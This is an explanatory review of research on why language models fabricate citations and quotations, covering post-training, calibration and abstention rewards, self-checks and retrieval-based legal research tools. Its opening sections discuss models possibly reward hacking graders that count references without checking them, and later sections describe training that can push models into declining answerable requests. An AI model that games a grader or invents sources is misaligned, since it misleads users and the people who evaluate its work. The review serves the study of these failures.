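Instruction-following is a simpler explanation. A post-trained model has learned to do what users ask, and the prompt asks for at least two citations. If the model doesn't know two relevant works, it can comply only by inventing some. In the extreme case, the question is about a work that doesn't exist, and no honest answer can meet the request. This explanation doesn't require training to have rewarded fabrication, and it resembles the "over-compliance" that Gao and colleagues inferred from their experiments with neurons.

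The timing of the rise also fits instruction-following better. Most of the rise came from fine-tuning on example answers, in which a model imitates text and receives no reward. The model could have learned from these examples that good answers include sources, without learning to check whether it knows any. Training on preferences between answers, the first stage to use something like a reward, added a smaller rise. Rewards could still have influenced the fine-tuning indirectly if other post-trained models wrote some of the example answers.

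The two explanations are hard to separate because graders reward models for following instructions. A grader can easily see that an answer has two references, but has to look them up to find out whether they exist. A model that learns to get high ratings from such a grader is both following instructions and exploiting the fact that references are harder to check than to count.

Naboulsi concludes that distinguishing reward hacking from a habit of complying requires an experiment that changes the reward during training. A researcher could fine-tune one model on example answers, then train three copies of it on the same prompts. The first copy would be rewarded for every citation, the second only for citations confirmed to exist, and the third for something unrelated to citations. If the first copy fabricated much more than the third, even when both gave the same number of citations, that would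 be strong evidence for reward hacking. If all three fabricated at similar rates when asked for sources, the habit of complying would be enough to explain the fabrication.

If rewards cause the fabrication, developers should be able to reduce it a great deal by checking references during training. If the cause is general compliance, they also need to train models on examples in which the right response to a request for sources is to give fewer than the user wanted, or none.

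Post-training doesn't have to increase fabrication, because it also teaches models to refuse, as with the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Naboulsi tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the best commercial models.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The example answers used in post-training may contribute to fabrication. Developers usually want these answers to be accurate and well sourced, but even an accurate answer may contain facts and references that the model hasn't already learned. Training the model to reproduce such an answer may also teach it to generate statements it has no basis for.

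Gekhman and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2024. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they found that fine-tuning a model on new information can reduce hallucination at first, but the rate later rises. One interpretation is that the model first learns to answer questions with what it already knows, and only later memorizes the unfamiliar facts and develops a habit of answering beyond its knowledge.

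This would explain why fabrication rises so sharply at the first stage of post-training, but Naboulsi didn't examine which references the example answers contained. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a base model on equally well-sourced answers, using only references that the base model can already recall for one copy and only references that it can't for the other. If unfamiliar references cause the increase, the second copy should fabricate more.

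False references in training examples could have a similar effect. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) had language models attempt research-level mathematics problems so that smaller models could learn from the attempts. Many of these attempts contained fabricated citations. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on the unfiltered attempts, it produced degenerate text and hallucinations. They suspect that the citations contributed, but other attempts had declined to solve the problem, so the cause is unclear. For later training, they changed the prompt and used keyword lists to filter out suspect attempts.

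### Citing sources without a search tool

Son and colleagues also found that newer models cite many more works than older ones when they solve mathematics problems without internet access. They gave 90 problems, most of them probably unsolved, to four pairs of models with downloadable weights, each pair consisting of an older and a newer generation. One language model picked out everything in the responses that looked like a reference, and another searched the web for each one. The second model judged 3,492 of the 19,864 mentions (17.6%) to be fake, and more than half of the responses contained at least one fake.

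| Older and newer model | Mentions per response | Fake mentions per response | Share fake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2 → 20.1 |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5 → 21.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2 → 14.7 |

Together, the newer models mentioned 5.6 times as many references as the older ones and 5.0 times as many fake ones. A given reference was therefore about as likely to be fake as one from the older models, but a reader would encounter many more fakes. Base and post-trained models likewise seem to differ more in the number of references they give than in the accuracy of those references.

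Son and colleagues suggest that training with search tools could be the reason. Developers now often train models to look up sources and reward them for basing their claims on what they find. A model may learn from this that a good answer cites papers. Without the search tool, it may still cite papers, but invent the references it would normally have found.

The idea is plausible, and the increase appears in models from three developers. But the researchers present the idea as a hypothesis because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and other parts of their post-training. Newer models may also write longer responses, which would increase the number of mentions. Testing the hypothesis would require training the same model with and without search tools and comparing how often each version cites sources without access to them.

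None of these problems included an explicit request for sources, but a request may be implicit in the kind of question. Across the eight models, 67% of responses to the research problems contained a word such as "paper" or "journal", compared with 10% for problems from a high-school competition.

Changing the model's task can also reduce fabrication. Son and colleagues had an older Qwen3 model answer 500 of the research problems twice, once with and once without an added instruction to attempt the problem itself and identify any steps it couldn't resolve. With the instruction, the share of responses with a fabricated citation fell from 38% to 7%. The share that declined to attempt the problem fell from 22% to zero, so the model didn't avoid fabrication by refusing more often. When the researchers manually reviewed 100 earlier responses, most of those that made no real attempt had listed related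 papers and declared the problem open. The instruction may have helped by replacing these literature surveys with mathematical work, which requires fewer references.

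## Whether self-checks and calibration training reduce invented specifics

Without a search tool, developers can still try to reduce false references by having a model check its own output, or by training it to state its confidence honestly or to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Self-checks catch many invented references but miss some of the most plausible ones. The training methods help with short factual questions, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they reduce false citations.

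### Asking who wrote the work

Steven Schwartz tried the simplest self-check when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT replied that it was. Agrawal and colleagues tried a less direct check by asking a model several times, in separate sessions, who wrote the work it had cited. The answers should agree if the work is real and the model has learned about it, but they may differ if the model made the title up, because there are no authors to recall. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask open-ended questions.

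In one test, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2 each named five works on each of 200 computer science topics. A title counted as invented if a Bing search for its exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the GPT-4 titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and the other models invented 59.6% to 76.7%.

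Each model then answered two kinds of question about its own titles:

- **Direct questions** asked whether the work exists. The researchers used three wordings, collected ten answers to each, and took the share of "yes" answers as the score.
- **Author questions** asked three times who wrote the work. The same model then estimated how much the lists of names overlapped, and the average overlap was the score. If two lists are identical and the third has no names in common with them, the three pairs overlap by 100%, 0% and 0%, so the title scores 0.33.

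Asking GPT-4 who wrote a paper separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.878, while the plainest direct question about whether the paper exists scored 0.887. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the author questions did better than the direct ones. Combining both types worked best for every model, but no method was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models. This may be because weaker models also give inconsistent authors for real works.

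Agrawal and colleagues got good results from direct questions, which they asked repeatedly in fresh sessions. Schwartz's experience need not conflict with this, because he asked only once, in the conversation that had produced the case. A model can answer "yes" most of the time for nearly every title and still do so slightly less often for invented ones, and a single answer can't show that difference.

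Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that the fault may lie more in how it generates text than in what it has learned. But the check may only measure how strongly the model associates a title with particular names, and it can form such associations for false titles too.

### False references that pass the check

GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, in all three answers, named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real book *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", John Tukey, who wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis*, appeared in two of the three answers. The researchers also examined 30 titles from ChatGPT and 30 from GPT-4 that Bing had not found. One title in each set got a perfect consistency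 score, and both were very similar to the titles of real books.

These mistakes look more like distorted memories of real books than pure inventions. The model links the false title to a real book and consistently names that book's authors. Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' internal activity, where errors based on a real association were much harder to detect than guesses.

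Asking a model who wrote a cited paper can't expose a misgrounded citation, because a real paper has the same authors whatever claim it is cited for. For quotations, the equivalent check would be to ask for the words again and compare the versions. No one seems to have tested this, and it would probably miss many misquotations. Cooper and colleagues found that a model can be far more likely to write one slightly altered version of a passage than the exact text, so repeated attempts could agree on the same wrong words.

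The check can also flag real works whose authors the model can't name. Zhong and colleagues found that models can hardly ever name a paper's authors when it has at most two citations, and such papers make up 36.9% of the 1.9 million in their collection. This would be a serious problem when checking a bibliography written by a person. It should matter less for references a model produces from memory, because these tend to be well known. In Naser's test, the verified references had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model.

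### Repeating the request

Recent studies have tested a simpler check on newer models, repeating the original request to see which references recur. Naser ran each prompt three times on ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the references that a model gave in only one run, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three runs.

Agreement between different models was an even better sign that a reference was real. Only 16.5% of titles given by a single model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Xu and colleagues also found that real references were more stable across repeated runs. On their measure, average stability reached 0.58 for real references in the most consistent model, but never exceeded 0.23 for invented ones.

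These results support the idea that invented references vary more than real ones, and suggest that this is still true of newer models. They don't show whether the author questions still work, since neither study used them.

Filtering by repetition also discards real sources, probably the less famous ones. More than a quarter of the references that appeared only once were real. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the references that appeared most often were landmarks such as the U-Net paper in computer vision, which a researcher who needs help finding sources is likely to know already.

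Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models are closely related. Naser measured the titles two models shared as a fraction of all the titles either one gave. This was 0.15 to 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Related models may share mistakes as well as knowledge. Repeated answers from a single model are even less independent. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a widespread misconception consistently and confidently, so agreement among its answers is weaker evidence than agreement with a reliable outside record. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that looking titles up in an index would be more accurate than their method.

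### Measured signals and stated confidence

Asking a model once how confident it is takes little computation, but Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing Without Naming* that such ratings were useless for predicting one kind of failure, while signals computed from the model were often informative.

Researchers asked six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to name words from their definitions, using 1,503 definitions in English and 903 in Chinese. A model failed on a definition if none of its 21 attempts gave an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English definitions and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones.

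In one example, Qwen2.5-72B received a definition of "unilateralism" and answered "isolationism" all 21 times. Yet it could pick the right word from four options, and it produced the word in all 20 further attempts when told the first letter. This was an unusually clear case, but many failures were similar. When models were given the first letter of English words they had failed to name, they succeeded 61.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% when they just tried again. A model may therefore have learned a word even when it fails to produce it.

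Before each naming task, the models also rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could pick the word from four options. These ratings predicted naming failures no better than chance. A version of the question designed to spread the ratings out did little better, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.59. The researchers compared the ratings with four signals computed from the model:

- how much its 20 sampled answers varied;
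- the probability it assigned to its own answer being correct;
- a probe of its internal activity;
- the probability it gave to the token "Yes" when asked whether it could pick out the word.

All four were better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84, and the first two were the best.

The comparison somewhat understates the accuracy of the ratings, because the models rated their chance of recognizing a word and the researchers scored those ratings against whether the models could name it. The models recognized most of the words they failed to name, so a high rating before a failure was often justified. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the probability of "Yes" came from the same question and was still informative.

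The computed signals also have limits. The other five models' average failure rate on a word predicted failure better than any probe did, so the probes may mostly detect which words are hard. Measuring variation in the answers also misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Qwen gave 21 identical answers of "isolationism," and GPT-4 gave three identical answers about Hillier and Lieberman.

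The study has only limited bearing on citations. It excluded proper nouns, which include the names of authors, journals and legal cases. The first-letter hint also recovered only 2.0% of answers in a test on 300 other facts, so the results for words may not extend to other kinds of knowledge. The models gave their ratings before answering, whereas someone checking a reference would ask for a rating afterwards.

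### Rewarding honest confidence

One possible reason for poor confidence ratings is that standard training for correct answers doesn't reward good ones. A model gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for an answer it can reliably give. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and added a penalty known as the Brier score:

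reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A correct answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The average reward is then:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

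The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Some penalties for poor calibration lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a guess with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

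The Brier penalty doesn't make abstaining better than guessing. If a model gives a reference with a 30% chance of being correct and states 30% confidence, it scores 0.3² = 0.09 on average. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, so it scores at most 0, and only when the stated confidence is zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct scores slightly more. To make abstaining worthwhile, a developer would have to reward it separately. With a reward of 0.25, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, since 0.5² = 0.25.

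Software could still use calibrated confidence scores to keep false references from readers, by hiding every reference that scores below a chosen level. How well this works depends on whether false references get lower scores than real ones.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two passages. They left out one or both passages in two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares the base model with versions trained for correctness alone and with the Brier penalty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. The six other tests cover trivia, obscure facts, science, mathematics and common sense.

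| Test | Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests | None (base model) | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests | Correctness only | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests | With Brier penalty | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

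On HotpotQA, the penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The reward mattered much more than the instructions. Telling the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The AUROC improved less, to 0.69. The model's confidence was close to its accuracy on average but separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, so software that hid low-confidence answers would hide many correct ones and show many wrong ones. On the other tests, the model was still overconfident and sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

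No one has tested whether this would help with references. The closest tests cover obscure facts, but none of them requires the model to give a source. The HotpotQA training may also teach a different skill, because the model could learn to notice when a passage is missing rather than to judge its own recall, which it has to do when citing from memory.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (2025) builds abstention into the training reward, giving the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, a guess then earns more than abstaining only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, abstention quickly fell almost to zero. With the three-part reward, the model kept abstaining on some questions.

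*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards abstention more. On short questions, the model gets 1 point for a correct answer or for saying it is uncertain, and 0 for a wrong answer. The table shows, for each reward, when a guess with probability p of being right would earn more than abstaining.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | When a guess earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Whenever p is above 0 |
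| Correctness with Brier penalty, honest confidence | 1 − (1 − p)² | −p² | 0 | Whenever p is above 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −1 | 0 | When p is above 0.5 |
| Full credit for uncertainty | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

Because uncertainty earned full credit, a model could have gotten a perfect score by never answering. Qwen3-8B still answered many questions after training, abstaining on 55.2% of those in PopQA, which asks about things of varying fame, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper's explanation is that the easiest way for a model to raise its reward without changing much is to keep the answers it is confident about and abstain on the rest.

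The training lowered accuracy by less than 15% of its original level. A model that had answered 30 questions in 100 correctly would still get at least 25 right. The loss was much larger in the experiment by Obeso and colleagues, who stopped a model whenever a probe of its activity gave a warning and lost more than half of its correct answers. The two losses are only roughly comparable because the models and questions were different.

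*KARL* (2026) describes how a fixed reward for abstention can create an "abstention trap," in which the model gets stuck abstaining before it has learned to find the correct answers. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a model gives three wrong answers and abstains once, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstention even though it earned no points. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions are common early in training.

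*TruthRL* found the opposite effect, a decrease in abstention, in groups that included a correct answer. The outcome may therefore depend on how often the model is right at the start of training. Models usually get references to obscure works wrong at first, so they might learn to decline every request for such references, including those they could have answered after more reasoning.

The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate values could reduce wrong answers considerably without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.3, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 30%. Raising the reward for abstaining prevents more errors but makes the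 model withhold more correct answers.

There is little reason to assume these results carry over to citations. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares training a model to abstain with filtering its answers by calibrated confidence, but it covers only short factual answers without retrieval. Abstaining is more complicated when a user asks for ten references, because the model may need to give six and say it can't recall four more.

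Grading errors could also be worse for citations. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that an exact-match grader may reject a correct answer because its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. Reference-checking software makes a similar mistake when it rejects a real but obscure paper because it can't find it. If developers used this software to set rewards, they would train the model to avoid citing obscure papers even when it remembered them correctly.

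### Abstention in checking scripture quotations

The most closely related research on quotations studies software that checks them. The IslamicEval contest required every system to label every quotation from the Quran and hadiths. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, ICML 2026) instead allowed the software to abstain.

They combined seven language model outputs, some already public and some from their own runs with models from different families. For each quotation, they measured how far the outputs disagreed with the majority. If six of the seven agree, disagreement is low and the software can accept the majority label. If they split four to three, it may be safer to leave the quotation to a person.

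The researchers chose the cut-off by estimating how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Suppose the software made three errors in 100 labelled quotations. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher because the sample is small. A Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method for such counts, gives an upper limit of about 7.6% with 95% confidence. Picking the best of many cut-offs would make this limit too optimistic, so the researchers used a stricter one. With ten cut-offs, for example, the limit would rise to about 11%.

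On the contest's development data, the method beat the best contest score when it abstained on 14% of quotations. When it left 44% to a person, 94% of its remaining labels were correct, which is about 53 right and three wrong for every 100 quotations. The comparison with the contest is rough because the official test labels are not public. The statistical guarantee holds only if future quotations resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

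Here the checker abstains, not the model that writes the quotations. A fabricated verse stays in the answer when the checker abstains, so the method doesn't reduce fabrications. It helps only if someone checks or removes the remaining quotations.

Detecting a false answer and producing the right one are also different abilities. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) describes a model that sometimes detected a wrong answer but could not supply the correct one. The model also accepted some wrong answers because they sounded plausible, and sometimes rejected an answer and then chose an equivalent one.

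Two studies measured whether models abstain when answering questions about Islamic law. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rulings from the four main Sunni schools. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and the Arabic model Fanar were better at abstaining. In *IslamicLegalBench*, models rarely abstained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 3.66% of questions, slightly more than the others, while two weaker models gave incorrect answers on 38% to 43%.

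### Abstention in recent commercial models

Developers now report how often their models abstain, but mostly on short questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, uses AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge in 41 subjects without web access. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so, like the reward in *TruthRL*, it penalizes errors but not abstentions.

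Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. A net score can hide such differences, because a model would score 0.57 if it answered 57% of questions correctly and abstained on the rest, or if it never abstained and got 21.5% wrong. The card's section on factual hallucinations doesn't include a test of citations or quotations.

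Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model better at abstaining. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and the best overall score on AA-Omniscience, but ranked 15th on avoiding wrong answers by admitting ignorance. Such a model could make few mistakes about well-known papers and still invent references when it doesn't remember the real ones.

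The biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much abstention can help with citations. Claude Opus 4.8, which often declined, fabricated only slightly fewer references than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. But Opus 4.8 supplied at most 38 real references per 100 requests, compared with about 77 for Sonnet 4.5. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't measure the effect of abstention alone. Still, if Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it was about to invent a reference, the ones it supplied should have been unusually reliable, but about a fifth of them were fabricated.

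## What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

A model that can look up sources doesn't have to choose between guessing and abstaining. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Tools that work this way seem to invent few sources, but they still make false claims about real ones and can misquote a document even when its full text is in the prompt.

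### One request, step by step

*Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, describes a question that Lexis+ AI, a research assistant from the legal publisher LexisNexis, mishandled at several steps. The question was about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, so the right answer was that there are none. Lexis+ AI instead offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision from 2010.

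The problem began with the search. Many systems convert the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their content, then return the documents whose lists are closest to the question's, even if none is relevant. Magesh and colleagues suspect that *Luther v. Locke* came up because the plaintiff's name is William Luther and the court's short order uses the word "judge" nine times. This kind of search can also confuse similar terms. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept.

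The system then has to select which documents and passages to give the model. Similar wording doesn't show whether a case is important, applies in the right place or is still good law. *Luther v. Locke* was hardly notable, since it had been cited only once outside its own history. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law. As support it cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned *Arturo D.*

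Next, the model has to read the passages correctly. Lexis+ AI wrote that the plaintiff in *Luther v. Locke* was appealing a decision by a Judge Ellis, which contradicts its claim that Wilgarten wrote the opinion, and the real author was a third judge. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a competing tool from Thomson Reuters, described the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States* as the opposite of what it was. In another answer, it attributed to a court a policy that the defendant had announced.

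While writing, the model can add material that no document contains. The Westlaw tool described a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that doesn't exist, apparently because it had retrieved a 1996 court decision on the subject. Magesh and colleagues also warn that a model may follow a general rule even when the retrieved document describes an exception, because its training may have included far more text about the rule.

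Retrieval tools can also make errors when they attach citations. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the Westlaw tool adds citations after it has written the text and leaves out cases that its database marks as no longer good law. One answer included a sentence from an overruled Missouri case without any citation. If they are right, the tool omits the citations that readers need to check its least reliable claims.

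### Commercial legal research tools

Both companies had advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval brought hallucinations "to nearly zero". To test these claims, Magesh and colleagues registered 202 questions in advance and ran them in spring 2024 on Lexis+ AI, the Westlaw tool and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters's own articles about legal practice. They also ran the same questions on GPT-4 without retrieval.

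Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exams. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers scored every answer by hand. A second scorer checked 48 answers and agreed with 85.4% of the original scores.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, didn't address the question or gave no source. The table shows the percentage of questions with each result.

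| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20 | 62 | about 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to help, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

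Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it gave complete answers to only 37 of every 100 questions. Of those 37 answers, 17 were hallucinated. That is nearly half, compared with 44% for the Westlaw tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI. The Westlaw tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

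These rates don't show how often the tools invented a case, because they combine every kind of false statement with misgrounded citations. The published examples suggest that invented cases were rare. Magesh and colleagues describe 20 hallucinations in detail, and none relies on a nonexistent case. The closest is the nonexistent paragraph of the bankruptcy rules. However, the 20 are not a random sample, because they were chosen to illustrate different problems. Magesh and colleagues also mention a separate report from 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, so the tool may have invented some cases.

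The researchers also estimated what caused the hallucinations. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers that each problem contributed to. Some answers had several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38 | 23 | 34 |
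| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Better search would apparently help Lexis+ AI most, while the Westlaw tool often found relevant documents but misread them. These are judgements, because the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages the model received.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. The products have also changed. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recommends reading the results with caution for that reason. Newer versions can still mislead lawyers who don't check the output. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court reviewed filings in October 2026 whose author had taken legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming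 them.

### References typed by the model or inserted by software

Nearly everything in the answer about Wilgarten was wrong, but the citation led to a real case. Whether a tool can guarantee even that depends on how it produces references. If the model types them, it can garble a title or invent a coauthor even with the correct record in its prompt. The alternative is for software to insert each reference from a database. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes one such design:

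1. The database gives every passage an identifier, and the search returns passages together with their identifiers.
2. The model writes its answer and puts only an identifier after each claim.
3. Ordinary software checks that each identifier belongs to a passage the search returned.
4. The software replaces the identifier with the full reference from the database.

If the model makes up an identifier, the software finds no match and can remove it. The model never writes an author, title or year, so it can't get them wrong. This design prevents fabricated citations, but the model can still misground a citation by putting a valid identifier after a claim that the passage doesn't support.

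Tay, a librarian, writes that academic search tools have largely solved the problem of invented references, and cites a 2023 thesis that found none in early versions of Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace. Tay says the same of academic "deep research" tools, which run many searches before writing a longer report. The evidence is mostly professional experience, but the tools' design makes the claim plausible. The remaining errors usually come from the database, such as a wrong year in a record that merges a preprint with the published article.

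This design requires a known collection of documents. A general chatbot that searches the open web can't easily use it, because most web pages don't have a reliable bibliographic record. That may be one reason models with web search still got many fields wrong in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

A model can retrieve passages with exact references and still answer incorrectly. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, divided the Quran into 6,236 verses, each with its own identifier, so every retrieved verse has one exact reference. A small Qwen3 model answered 21.85% of questions about Islam correctly without retrieval and 38.85% with it. Letting the model search repeatedly and open individual verses raised this to 48.90%, still less than half. In one error, the model with ordinary retrieval confused dawn with sunrise when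 asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins. Some of the other errors may be due to the collection, because many questions concern inheritance law and jurisprudence, which the Quran alone may not settle.

### False references already on the web

A chatbot that searches the web can also find references that someone else invented. Tay looked into a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing works are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so the reference may have begun as a human mistake, although Tay doubts that all the dates are reliable.

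When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and linked to a page from another journal, which only cited the nonexistent paper. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that identified the reference as false, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Although this was an informal test of one reference, it shows how retrieval can support a fabrication by finding a source that repeats it.

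Tay argues that such references can become more convincing over time, because researchers may take a Google Scholar entry as proof that the work exists and cite it themselves. Some publishing platforms also automatically add a library link to every reference, and that link can open a catalogue page that looks like the record of a real work.

Tools that search a curated index should be much less exposed to this. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, the indexes behind many academic search tools, appear to show only references that they can match to a work they hold. They can still mistakenly link a false reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gets an undeserved citation, and the false reference looks real.

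### Quoting a supplied text

Models don't always copy quotations faithfully from a document in the prompt, though this should be much easier than quoting from memory. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026), models read transcripts of interviews between parents and special-education teachers and drafted goals for the child. They also had to supply a quotation for each concern the parent had raised.

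A quotation counted as verbatim if it appeared in the transcript as one continuous string, ignoring spaces and variant forms of the same character. The table shows the results for four commercial or open models without extra training.

| Model | Verbatim quotations | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6 |

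Some of these failures are trivial, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini both rise to 59.4% if punctuation differences are also ignored. The test used only ten interviews, all synthetic. The instructions asked for concerns in the parent's own words but didn't say the quotations had to be exact, so the gap may reflect how each model understood the request rather than how well it can copy.

A second study supports that explanation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them 222 clinical questions. They told the models to follow each claim with a short quotation copied verbatim. This time, 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the source, as did all 1,065 from Claude Opus 5. The source texts also differed between the two studies, and tidy English guidelines may be easier to quote than rambling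 Chinese speech. Still, the explicit instruction probably accounts for much of the improvement.

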